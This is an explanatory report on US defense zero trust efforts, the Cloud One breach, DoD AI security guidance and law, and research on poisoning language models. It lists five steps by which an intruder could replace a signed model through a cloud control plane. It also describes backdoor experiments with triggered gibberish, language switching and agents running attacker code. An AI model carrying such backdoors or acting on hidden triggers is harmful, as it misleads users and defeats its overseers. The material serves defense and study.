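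In a hypothetical test, the red team uses a stolen login on an ordinary laptop to try to reach a personnel server in another zone. The blue team checks whether the enforcement point refuses the connection, whether a log records the attempt, and whether an alert reaches an analyst. Suppose the connection is refused but the alert never arrives. The two teams correct the alert rule together, and the red team tries again. This time the analyst sees the alert, and the system passes.

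A pass means that the protections an activity calls for were in place and worked when the testers tried them. This is much better evidence than a component's own report that it has completed its activities. Testing can also expose mistakes that no document would reveal, such as alerts sent to an address nobody reads.

The score is weaker evidence of how Flank Speed would hold up against a determined enemy. It describes the system after the testers helped to repair it. The assessment also combined attacks with what PEO Digital calls "service demonstrations", so a pass on some activities may mean only that an engineer showed a feature working. The testers weren't entirely independent, because the chief information officer's organisation wrote the 152 activities and Microsoft supplied the software under test. But Microsoft's engineers know the product's weak points better than most outsiders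 do, and the exercise was meant to fix them.

The number of attempts matters too. Suppose each attack on a network has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others. A team that makes 100 attempts has a 37% chance of failing every time (0.99 to the power of 100), in which case the network would get a perfect score. An enemy who then makes 500 attempts has a better than 99% chance of getting in at least once. Real attacks are not independent, and good testers choose the most promising ones. But the Department faces hundreds of thousands of attempted attacks every day, according to the DoD Inspector General, and no test team can match that volume for a month.

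A score also becomes outdated, because administrators add accounts and change firewall rules every week, and researchers discover new flaws in software that seemed sound when it was tested. Since the roadmap has no activity specifically for protecting a model, even a score of 152 out of 152 gives very little information about whether the model has poisoned training data or a backdoor.

### Testing the testers' workload

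In January 2026 the Department's portfolio office acknowledged that it had limited capacity to check compliance and asked companies how AI and automation could speed up purple team assessments, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to use AI, automation for zero trust assessments* (2026). It wanted commercial products that could evaluate unclassified and secret networks against the 91 target-level activities and ten further acceptance criteria. Among other things, it asked vendors how their tools would simulate realistic attacks and write the final report.

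Rough arithmetic explains the interest. The inspector general counted 45 component-level plans. One team spending a month on each component, as the Navy's testers did on Flank Speed, would need almost four years, but fewer than 21 months remained before the deadline. Even that estimate may be low, because a large component such as the Army has many networks to test.

Automation could also keep scores up to date. A tool could repeat the stolen-login attack every night and report within hours if a change had reopened a path to the personnel server. It would be less useful for finding new kinds of attack if it mostly repeated known ones. If one AI tool both carried out the attacks and wrote the assessment, an error in its model of the network could affect both. A human tester could guard against this by planting a few known weaknesses and checking that the tool reports them. The tool would also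 need protection, because its records would show where the network is weak.

### The rest of the Department

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon 14% of the way to zero trust compliance* (2025) quoted an official as saying in February 2025 that the Department was 14% of the way to making all its enterprise networks compliant by the deadline. That figure is now old, and progress may not be steady, since a component may spend two years buying equipment and then complete many activities at once. Defense One's *Pentagon preps for end-of-year, zero trust blitz* reported that in September 2025 Resnick was still telling components that it was "time to buy" and that they would need all of the remaining two years.

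The inspector general's audit explains some of the delay. Congress had required every component to submit a plan with a schedule, costs and measures of progress. The auditors examined 11 of the 45 plans and found that seven had everything required. The other four cases are revealing:

- The Defense Media Activity left out its schedule and purchases because it did not yet know what computers and software it had.
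- The National Guard Bureau sent an incomplete plan 107 days late. Its officials had believed that the Army's and Air Force's plans would cover its systems.
- The Defense Finance and Accounting Service was waiting for DISA to decide what Thunderdome would offer.
- The Defense Legal Services Agency submitted nothing, because it needed information from DISA, which hosts its systems.

At every organisation except the Defense Media Activity, officials were waiting for another organisation to do the work or assuming that it would. The same could easily happen to a machine learning pipeline with several owners. The Media Activity's problem would also arise there, because an organisation cannot put an enforcement point in front of a model registry it has not found. All four organisations agreed to act on the auditors' recommendations, although the auditors considered part of the National Guard Bureau's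 response inadequate.

The DoD Inspector General also criticised the lack of zero trust policies for weapons. Officials said that continuous checks could delay a weapon at the moment of firing. The acting chief information officer promised policies for infrastructure and weapon systems by December 2026.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that four of the Department's large business system programs had no plan in 2025 for adopting zero trust by the deadline, and two lacked an approved cybersecurity strategy of any kind. None of these audits measured whether zero trust stops attackers, but they show that a large part of the Department could not yet test this in 2025.

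### The breach of Cloud One

The Air Force began Cloud One in 2017 to give its programs one place to run their software. It uses clouds from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Scores of applications depend on it. One combines radar data from across North America for air defense, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

Reuters reported the breach on 27 November 2026, in a story AsiaOne ran as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). The Associated Press published a milder account a day later, which ABC News ran as *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026). Officials have confirmed almost nothing. The Air Force told Reuters that it does not comment on the security of specific systems, and the Pentagon has said in general terms that its mission-critical operations are safe. The details come from five anonymous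 sources for Reuters and one for the Associated Press, and their accounts partly disagree.

| Question | Reuters, in AsiaOne | Associated Press, in ABC News |
|---|---|---|
| When? | Staff discovered the intrusion within the past month or so, during an upgrade (two sources) | The hackers got in early in 2026 |
| How? | Through a software flaw that led to the control plane (one source) | No account given |
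| How serious? | "A big deal" (one source) | A minor nuisance |
| What did the hackers reach or take? | Reuters could not establish the full scope, or whether they stole data | No classified or mission-critical systems affected |
| What followed? | A pause in moving office applications to Cloud One (three sources); some users lost administrator rights (one source) | Cyber Defense Command dealt with the threat, and two White House councils are investigating |

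The two dates are compatible. If hackers entered early in the year and nobody noticed until about October, they had access for perhaps half a year or more, which is worrying because zero trust relies on monitoring to find intruders before they get far. The sources may also have been describing different stages of the same investigation, or one of them may have been wrong.

The response to the breach kept the Air Force from updating applications on Cloud One just as technology companies were disclosing a new batch of serious software flaws, according to Reuters. Freezing a platform during an investigation can preserve evidence and stop an intruder from making unnoticed changes, but it also leaves known flaws unpatched.

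The breach does not prove that zero trust fails, because neither news agency reported whether Cloud One had passed a purple team assessment, and the deadline was still ten months away. The Department of the Air Force CIO's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive* reports that Air Force officials spent eight hours in April 2025 reviewing their zero trust work, including the steps that remained before 2027. The breach is, however, evidence against assuming that a secure platform will stay secure. In 2023, Cloud One's leaders had boasted of a "100 per cent success rate" against intrusion attempts. Experts made a similar point about the 2027 deadline, calling zero trust "a moving target, not an end state", according to Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*.

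### Control of the controls

The most important detail in the Reuters story, about the control plane, comes from one source, who compared the control plane to a universal remote. An intruder who controlled it could in theory check the condition of military aircraft or track spare parts, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

A cloud platform's control plane is the set of services administrators use to start and stop machines, create accounts, grant permissions and change network rules. It is broader than the control plane in NIST's diagram, but the two overlap because a cloud's management services usually also hold the access rules.

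Rose and colleagues warned that an intruder who takes over the policy engine or policy administrator can approve any request. Every enforcement point will then let the request through, even though it is working properly. Microsegmentation doesn't help much either, since the intruder can open a path between two zones.

Software flaws, including those in zero trust products, can also let an attacker bypass the login. The administrators of a control plane may use strong passwords, hardware keys and approved laptops, but these don't stop an attacker who exploits a mistake in the code that checks them.

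The DoD Inspector General notes that the Department's zero trust architecture calls for central management and distribution of policy, and Thunderdome will bring many agencies onto one design. Centralisation helps because a small agency could hardly build anything as thorough, and one team can repair a flaw for everyone. But a flaw in a shared control component could also expose every agency that uses it.

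### What this would mean for a machine learning pipeline

No public report says that the Cloud One intruders touched any machine learning work. The case is still relevant because teams commonly train and run models on cloud platforms, where the control plane manages almost every stage. It controls which data and code a training job uses and which machines the job runs on. It manages the keys that decrypt datasets and weights, and often the keys that sign finished models. It also controls who can write to the registry and which version of a model the serving endpoint loads.

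Take the truck-repair chatbot again, and suppose that an intruder controls the platform beneath it. The intruder could replace the model in five steps:

1. Create a new service account with a plausible name and permission to read and write in the registry.
2. Copy the chatbot's weights and train the copy further on false repair advice, using the organisation's own cluster.
3. Sign the altered model with the organisation's genuine key and store it as a routine new version.
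4. Tell the serving endpoint to load that version.
5. Delete the service account and, if the platform also holds the logs, the records of what it did.

The intruder would pass every enforcement point by using a valid account with the right permission. A file monitor would accept the new hash if the intruder could update the list of approved hashes. The mechanics would notice nothing until the chatbot gave bad advice, and they might not notice the problem even then.

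The owner could make this much harder by keeping some safeguards outside the platform's control. Logs could go to a separate system that accepts new entries but no deletions. The signing key could sit in a hardware device that needs two people to operate it. Anyone who compared the model in use with a list of approved hashes stored elsewhere would detect the switch. None of these measures requires new technology, but each slows down the engineers who release models.

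Recovering from an intrusion would be harder for a model than for most software. A programmer who distrusts a running program can usually rebuild it from source code that people can read, whereas nobody can read a model's weights that way. If the owner has an outside record of a good version's hash, finding an untouched copy is easy, but a model trained during the intrusion has no good version to compare it with. If an intrusion lasted from early in the year until October, the owner would have to distrust every model trained in those months, and might have to check the data and repeat the training.

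### The people who run it

Someone might still notice step 4 of the attack. An experienced operator who knew no release was due that day could ask why the chatbot had changed. Software can also flag an unscheduled change, but somebody has to set up the alert and understand it when it arrives.

The most direct evidence on this point comes from the Department's office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). In its fiscal year 2021 report, DOT&E observed that red teams have difficulty disrupting critical missions where well-trained people actively defend networks that use zero trust concepts. A year later, it added that even partial zero trust could help commands fight through a cyberattack, provided they had trained and experienced defenders.

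These findings are encouraging, and they come from an office that tests military systems independently. But the tests involved zero trust and skilled defenders together, so the findings don't show how much each contributed. Good defenders might have done nearly as well on an older network. Measuring the effect of zero trust alone would require testing similar networks with and without it, staffed by people of similar skill. The office also admitted that shortages of people and resources limited its ability to imitate a hostile state's attackers.

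Stanton, DISA's director, also stressed training in the speech of 20 November 2026, a week before the Cloud One story broke. Stanton also commands Cyber Defense Command, which reportedly dealt with the breach. Harper reports that Stanton asked whether anyone in the audience had operated a zero trust environment, and described the work of configuring the wide area network, the firewalls and the enforcement points, and managing the small zones. Stanton called it "non-trivial" and said the Department had to train its people for it as it would for a weapon.

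Stanton said the Department was developing the training while it built the networks. But an operator trained only on the networks would know how to check who had changed the repair chatbot, but not how to tell whether the new version was safe to use.

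## The Pentagon's AI cybersecurity guide and the law that followed

Before mechanics can use the repair chatbot, an official has to accept the risk of the system that runs it. The Department has had a guide to this decision for AI systems since July 2024, but the guide does not cover zero trust. In December 2025 Congress ordered the Department to write a policy on AI security. No public copy had appeared by early December 2026.

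### How the Department approves a system

The Risk Management Framework is the Department's process for deciding whether a computer system is safe enough to use. The owner prepares by assigning responsibilities, then categorises the system by how much harm a leak, corrupted data or an outage would do. The owner selects security controls to match and implements them. An assessor checks whether the controls work. An authorising official reads the evidence and, if the remaining risk is acceptable, grants the authorisation to operate. The official may approve a system with known faults, but the owner must then keep a plan for fixing them. In the seventh and last step, the owner monitors the system for as long as it runs.

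The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) adapts this framework to AI. Much of the guide is advice, and components choose the suggestions that suit their systems, but every system must be authorised. The guide does not apply retroactively, though owners of systems already in operation should use it in their annual reviews.

The advice follows an AI system through its life:

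1. **Design and purchase.** Security staff join before the Department buys anything, and the team documents where the data comes from and how reliable it is.
2. **Development.** Engineers train the model in an environment that has its own authorisation, with limits on which people, devices and programs can reach the data. They keep the finished model in a secure catalogue.
3. **Deployment and use.** The team puts the model into operation, having decided beforehand what would make retraining necessary.
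4. **Monitoring.** Defenders watch for behaviour that departs from what the model learned. They also watch for floods of junk data, which an attacker can use to distort the model's outputs or to make the monitoring itself too expensive.
5. **Disposal.** The owner destroys the model's data, weights and test results. In a cloud, this means destroying the keys that decrypt them.

### The system is authorised, the model only assessed

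DoD divides a working AI system into two parts, the infrastructure layer and the model. The infrastructure layer consists of the processors, storage, network and security monitoring, and it surrounds the model "like a security wrapper". Only this layer needs an authorisation to operate. The model goes through Assess Only, a lighter process for technology that is not a complete system.

For the repair chatbot, approval would take four steps:

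1. The platform's owner takes the infrastructure layer through the full framework.
2. The chatbot's developers collect evidence about the model, including its source, its training, the results of security scans and tests, and a list of the software components it contains.
3. They add this evidence to the platform's authorisation file.
4. An assessor reviews the whole file, and the authorising official makes one decision about the platform with the model in it.

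When the developers retrain the chatbot six months later, they assess the new version and add the results to the file. They do not normally need a new authorisation, but the official can require one and should if the risk has changed.

This arrangement is practical because developers may want to update a model every few weeks, and requiring a full authorisation each time would leave mechanics with an outdated chatbot. The wrapper also relies on defenses that engineers know how to build, since login checks, encryption and network boundaries work much the same way around a model as around a payroll program.

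The guide is weakest on evidence about the model. Its scans look largely for known software flaws listed in a public catalogue. They can find an outdated library in the chatbot's code, but a backdoor in its weights has no catalogue entry. The Department requires rigorous testing of the model and a retest when engineers change the software around it, but the guide sets no fixed standard for passing. Developers and the authorising official must agree on what each check has to show.

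The guide also splits responsibility. Authorising officials "are not responsible for model performance", although performance figures should inform their decisions, and the guide refers readers to a separate toolkit for performance. This split makes sense for ordinary errors, but an attack on a model can look exactly like poor performance. If the chatbot wrongly tells mechanics to ignore an oil-pressure warning, the cause could be a planted false report or a gap in the manuals. Security staff might leave the problem to the performance testers, who might not think to look for an attacker.

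The toolkit comes from the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office, which has been short of people for this work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, found workforce and collaboration problems in its oversight of responsible AI. The Department counted 378 uses of AI at the time. The oversight office had filled three of its ten authorised positions as of February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The components do most of the testing themselves, but three people would still have difficulty helping every component that asked. The wider AI office has since been rebranded on President Trump's orders, and experts want it to publish more about its work (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

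### One threat and its fifteen controls

An appendix to the guide matches attacks to controls from NIST's catalogue. Each control has a code that starts with letters for its family, such as SR for supply chain risk management. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which is an extra requirement on top of the basic control.

The first threat in the appendix is a compromised supply chain, in which an attacker gets in through hardware, data, software or a model that DoD obtains from someone else. DoD lists 15 controls against this threat and marks whether each belongs to the infrastructure layer, the model or both.

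| Code | What it requires, in plain words | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| PM-9 | A strategy for managing risk across the organisation | Both |
| PM-11 | A definition of the mission and the protection it needs | Both |
| PT-1 | Written rules for handling personal information | Model |
| RA-3 | An assessment of likely threats and the harm they could do | Infrastructure |
| RA-3(1) | The same kind of assessment for the supply chain | Model |
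| SA-4 | Security requirements in the contract | Both |
| SA-4(2) | Design details from the supplier, showing how its safeguards work | Both |
| SA-4(3) | Proof that the supplier follows sound development methods | Both |
| SR-2 | A plan for managing supply chain risk | Infrastructure |
| SR-3 | A process for finding and fixing weaknesses in the supply chain | Model |
| SR-4 | A record of provenance | Model |
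| SR-4(3) | A check that the item is genuine and unaltered | Model |
| SR-6 | Regular reviews of suppliers | Both |
| SR-6(1) | Testing and analysis as part of those reviews | Infrastructure |
| SR-9 | Protection against tampering, and ways to detect it | Model |

Suppose the chatbot's developers start from a general language model sold by a company. An attacker who replaces the model file during delivery will probably fail, because under SR-4(3) the developers would compare the file's hash with the one the company published. Under SR-9, they should also detect any later change to the file in the registry.

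An attacker who poisoned the company's training data two years earlier has a much better chance. The file's hash matches because nobody has altered the file since the company finished it. The developers would have to find the problem through the contract, the company's description of its methods, or tests.

The list is weakest on testing. The enhancement for testing and analysis, SR-6(1), applies to the infrastructure but not to the model, even though a model is harder to judge from its documentation than a server is. The appendix partly makes up for this in the development phase, where the controls for models include penetration testing (CA-8) and developer testing (SA-11), though a backdoor could still escape both.

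Most of the 15 controls concern plans, contracts and suppliers, and these lie outside what zero trust can check.

In the first three phases, only the supply chain threat has its own list of controls. For development, a single list of about 200 controls and enhancements covers four threats: poisoning, unauthorised access, faulty configuration, and the theft of training data to build a copy of the model. For deployment, another long list covers 23 threats. A small team worried about poisoning could work through all 200 entries without learning which ones matter most. The guide presents the appendix as a starting point. In 2024 McKeown, then the Department's security chief, called the Department's set of AI controls "a little bit more vague" than its usual instructions, but "a start", according to Federal News Network.

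### Threats from the MITRE catalogue

The threats in the appendix come largely from ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS describes attackers' goals and the techniques they use to reach them. Its entries draw on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by red teams and security groups. DoD says the guide "heavily relies on ATLAS".

This reliance spares a small Army office from having to imagine every attack itself, and lets defenders in different organisations use the same name for the same technique. Evidence from real incidents also helps defenders focus on what attackers do rather than on what is only theoretically possible.

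An attacker's technique is not always a useful item on a defender's checklist. One of the 23 deployment threats is "Verify Attack", in which an attacker tests an attack before using it. The Department cannot stop this if the attacker tests on a private copy of the model. The list also includes "Full Model Access", a level of access an attacker gains that could lead to several kinds of harm, and "Misconfiguration", which may not involve an attacker.

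The catalogue also changes as people discover new attacks, while the guide's list has not changed since July 2025. The list includes "Injection Attacks" but does not mention prompt injection by name, and it has no entry for AI agents that misuse their tools. A team that followed the guide's advice and consulted ATLAS directly could find newer techniques, but it would have to choose the controls itself.

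### Why the guide leaves out zero trust

DoD covers zero trust in only three sentences near the beginning of the guide. It writes that zero trust will help secure its data "whether AI is involved or not", and therefore "how ZT integrates with AI systems is not addressed here".

This division of labour is sensible because the zero trust portfolio office already sets requirements for every network, and a second set in the guide could contradict them. The guide also includes much of zero trust under other names. Its controls include least privilege (AC-6), refusing network traffic unless a rule allows it (SC-7(5)), identifying devices before they connect (IA-3), and monitoring accounts for unusual use (AC-2(12)). A component that applied all four to the repair chatbot would have built a good part of a zero trust architecture around it.

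The stated reason is still a poor one, because it would also rule out encryption, passwords and locked doors. These protect data whether or not AI is involved, and the guide covers all of them. The Department also rejected this kind of reasoning when it wrote separate zero trust activities for operational technology, even though zero trust can protect a water plant as well as an office.

That reasoning also treats AI as one more place to keep data. A trained model reproduces some of what it learned, so a mechanic who isn't allowed to open a restricted fault report might get its contents by asking the chatbot. A model may also request data on its own. When the chatbot fetches a document to answer a mechanic's question, an enforcement point could apply the chatbot's permissions, the mechanic's, or only those they share. The last option is the safest, but neither the guide nor the zero trust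 roadmap has a rule for which permissions to apply.

In 2024 McKeown had already suggested applying some zero trust concepts to AI. Federal News Network reported that he proposed to keep checking an algorithm after it had passed its tests, to make sure it stayed "within tolerance". This extends zero trust from the people who use a model to the model itself. It would be a useful addition to the guide, which already calls for monitoring but doesn't connect it to decisions about access. For example, if the chatbot began to fail its test questions, a policy engine could withdraw its permission to order parts.

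Parts of the Department's zero trust overlays and its AI guide would be easy to connect because both use codes from the same catalogue. An engineer could look up least privilege in both and see which zero trust activities support it. Neither document covers the harder decisions, such as whose permissions the chatbot should use.

### What Congress ordered

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law in which Congress sets defense policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a single Department-wide policy for the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning, and names seven threats that the policy must cover. The table compares these threats with the guide. The last column is an inference about how far zero trust can help.

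| Threat in the law | Meaning | Nearest entry in the guide | What checking access can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model serialization attack | Hidden code runs when someone loads a saved model file | Supply chain compromise | Limit what the code can reach |
| Model tampering | Someone alters a model | Model poisoning | Keep out anyone without permission to change it |
| Data leakage | Private data escapes | Inference attacks | Protect stored data, but not what a permitted answer reveals |
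| Prompt injection | A model follows instructions hidden in what it reads | "Injection Attacks" | Limit the tools and data that the model can use |
| Model extraction | An attacker copies a model through its answers | "Extract Model" | Limit the number of questions per account |
| Jailbreak | A user talks a model out of its safety rules | None by name | Very little, because the user is allowed to ask |
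| Supply chain attack | An attacker gets in through a supplier | Supply chain compromise | Very little before delivery |

The list in section 1512 of the law is more up to date than the guide's, but the section does not mention data poisoning. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) nevertheless includes poisoning among the risks the policy must address. The omission may matter little, since the law introduces its list with "including" and the Department can add to it. Section 1513 separately covers the security of AI that the Department buys.

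The policy must also cover security throughout a system's life, recognised industry frameworks, standards for testing and monitoring, and staff training. Zero trust does not appear in the section, but the Department is free to include it in the policy. The requirement for a single policy would be a good opportunity to settle the questions the guide left open.

Congress also ordered a review of how well the Department's current practices work. The report must identify gaps and recommend fixes. It must also cover AI software that staff use without permission, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern.

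### Whether the policy and the report exist

The Department had 180 days to write the policy, so it was due on 16 June 2026. The report was due on 31 August. In July, DoD's online library still listed the tailoring guide and the instruction behind the Risk Management Framework, but no policy under section 1512. Three weeks before the report's deadline, the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* described it as still due. Neither the policy nor the report was available to the public in early December.

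The Department may still have met both dates. The library keeps many policy memos behind a login that requires a government identity card. The report goes to the two armed services committees, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. But universities and small companies that build models for the Department can make little use of a policy they cannot read, and they cannot point out its mistakes.

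Some newer measures overlap with what Congress wanted. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that an instruction on software took effect on 8 September 2026. It treats code written by AI as "unverified input", and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical for security or safety. Teams must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. These records give investigators a starting point if a coding model later turns out to have a backdoor. But the instruction mainly covers software that AI helps to write, and the chatbot's own training data would not necessarily fall under the same rule.

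*Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Mark Gorak, a senior official in the chief information officer's organisation, said in November that all cybersecurity roles will have AI as "a fundamental requirement in training". Section 1512 is more specific and calls for staff who can find and fix weaknesses in AI systems. An analyst who has learned to write reports with a chatbot can't necessarily tell when somebody has tampered with it. The Department is also short of about 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, so even a good course would leave many posts unfilled.

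Meanwhile, the administration has been trying to remove obstacles to AI. Its January 2026 strategy created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any "non-statutory requirement" that slows delivery, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board cannot waive the duty to have a policy under section 1512, because a statute imposes it. It might be able to waive particular rules within the policy, such as any rule requiring two weeks of tests for each new model, since the Department would have written those itself.

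### Other guidance, and a new name for the framework

The National Security Agency, which is part of the Department, connected AI and zero trust before the Department's guide appeared. In April 2024, the agency and its partners published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* for organisations running AI systems that others had built. They advised these organisations to adopt a zero trust mindset and assume that a breach had happened or would happen. The second version of the Department's guide later left out the connection between AI and zero trust.

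NIST is developing control overlays for AI that are closer to what the Department lacks. It proposed them in August 2025, with separate overlays for generative models, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. They would adapt the same catalogue of controls that the Department uses. Separate overlays should be easier to apply than one list of 200 controls, since a team with a simple image classifier could ignore the rules for agents.

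The Department has also been changing the framework itself. In September 2025 the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct and criticised the "previous" framework for its static checklists and manual processes. The Construct has five phases (design, build, test, onboard and operations) and ten principles, including automation and continuous monitoring. The announcement does not mention AI or zero trust.

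The new process keeps the old framework's steps. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct*, a diagram of the process, assigns all seven to the five phases. The design phase contains preparation, categorisation and selection, and each later phase contains one of the remaining steps. A companion sheet, DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets*, still refers to training for "RMF practitioners". The owner of the repair chatbot can therefore still use the tailoring guide, although it was written for the old framework.

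The larger change is in how long an approval lasts. Shery Thomas, a Navy technology official, said it was hard to get people to stop thinking of a "three-year approval process" and treat security as a continuous state, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense*. Thomas also said zero trust helps teams distinguish attacks from human error and contain failures.

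Continuous approval suits machine learning because a model's behaviour can drift as the world changes, and developers may replace the model several times in three years. But a dashboard that tracks only missing updates and failed logins won't show that a chatbot is giving dangerous advice. The chatbot's owner could add the result of a nightly test with known repair questions. The DoD CIO diagram already includes a watch officer who can disconnect a high-risk system, and a sudden fall in the test score would give that officer a reason to act.

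### Reporting AI incidents

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create a program to report, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Department, from development to operation. In *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), the law firm Wiley called the program the first of its kind and noted that the proposal included protected disclosures but left other details vague.

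The program could provide evidence that a chatbot's answer damaged an engine, whereas an access log can show only that a mechanic asked the question. If several bases reported similar damage, an analyst could trace it to one version of the model and look for the cause. This would depend on mechanics recognising that a bad answer should be reported, which they might not do if they blamed themselves.

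The same bill also has a section 1512, unrelated to the section 1512 already in law. The bill's section would create a framework for quickly bringing AI models onto the Department's shared platforms, including their security and authorisation. This framework could replace parts of the tailoring guide's procedure for assessing a model.

The House Armed Services Committee approved the bill, with 12 Democrats casting the only votes against it, MeriTalk reported. The reporting program takes effect only if the House and Senate agree on a final text that includes it and the president signs that text. As of early December 2026, there was no public record that this had happened.

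A separate Senate bill from Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would require companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more to report national security incidents to the Department within 72 hours of discovering them, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. The companies would have seven days to report serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour by a model, and would have to disclose who can access its weights.

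If thieves stole the general model's weights from the company that trained it, the Senate bill would require the company to tell the Department. A report that the finished chatbot was giving mechanics dangerous advice would more likely come through the House program.

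## Poisoned training data: the 250-document experiment

Section 1512's list of threats omits data poisoning. Two months before it became law, researchers showed that an attacker may need only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model. The same number worked for a small model and for one trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. Most of the researchers came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The result is a problem for zero trust because an enforcement point can check who supplied each document but can't tell which 250 are poisoned.

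### How the experiment worked

Anyone can put text on the internet, and AI companies collect a great deal of it for training. Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%. At that share, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) would take about 155,000 long documents.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether a fixed number of documents could poison models of different sizes. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights) from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller models on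 half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, training 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from the start of a genuine document, then the trigger, which was the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A successfully poisoned model would write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

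The researchers tested each model on 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *pᵢ* is the probability of the *i*-th token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as unpredictable as if someone had picked every token from 50 equally likely ones. Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250 the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

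The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Dilution did not help, possibly because larger models learn more from each example.

The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a general model into an assistant or a specialist. Souly and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough to make the attack succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the full training set had 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

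This result is the closest match to the case of the truck-repair chatbot, which the organisation fine-tunes on its own fault reports. A contractor who filed one false report every working day would have filed 90 in about four months.

### What the experiment leaves open

Producing gibberish is a harmless behaviour that is easy to teach. Anthropic said in its summary that the result might not hold for more complex behaviour, such as writing code with hidden flaws, or for larger models. The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters.

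The biggest doubt is whether a backdoor would survive later training. After a model has learned from web text, its developer usually trains it further on good answers and on people's preferences. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives this training, but they did test the German one. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples of German questions with English answers greatly weakened it, and similar training almost removed it from an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. However, these examples corrected the exact behaviour the researchers had planted, and a defender who doesn't know what a backdoor does can't choose examples that well.

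Anthropic also argued that an attacker's main problem is getting chosen text into the training data at all, not the number of documents required. An attacker who was sure of getting one web page in could make that page longer.

### Follow-up work in 2026

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard that part is for an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. The study simulated the posting to avoid harming real sites. About 3.4% of the pages in a large web archive had comment sections. The software that extracts text from pages kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives a 0.13% chance that a page the attacker tries will end up in the training data with the comment on it.

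At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. But their comments averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents in the October experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 short comments may not do the same damage.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which a backdoor made an AI agent download and run a program from an attacker's address. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. In the most successful version, the trigger was a file path containing a company's name, which could easily appear on that company's machines without the attacker's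 help.

When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test requests. A success rate of only 8% per try could produce that figure, since 1 − 0.92³² is about 93%. But an attacker may need only one success, and a busy agent makes far more than 32 attempts. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a capability test would not have alerted the owner.

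This experiment used roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. Hu and colleagues also tried 2,500, with a rarer trigger that an attacker would have to place in the agent's input, and the success rate fell from 20% to 1.4%, in a single training run. So nobody has shown that 250 documents can plant a harmful action that survives later training. The 1.4% rate is still worrying because 2,500 documents are not many and the Department may give an agent to thousands of people.

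The evidence on survival is mixed:

- In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, larger models kept the backdoor better. The success rate with the file-path trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.
- Graf and colleagues found the opposite when they taught models to prefer one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%.
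- *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean training on people's preferences deactivated a backdoor from an earlier round of fine-tuning.
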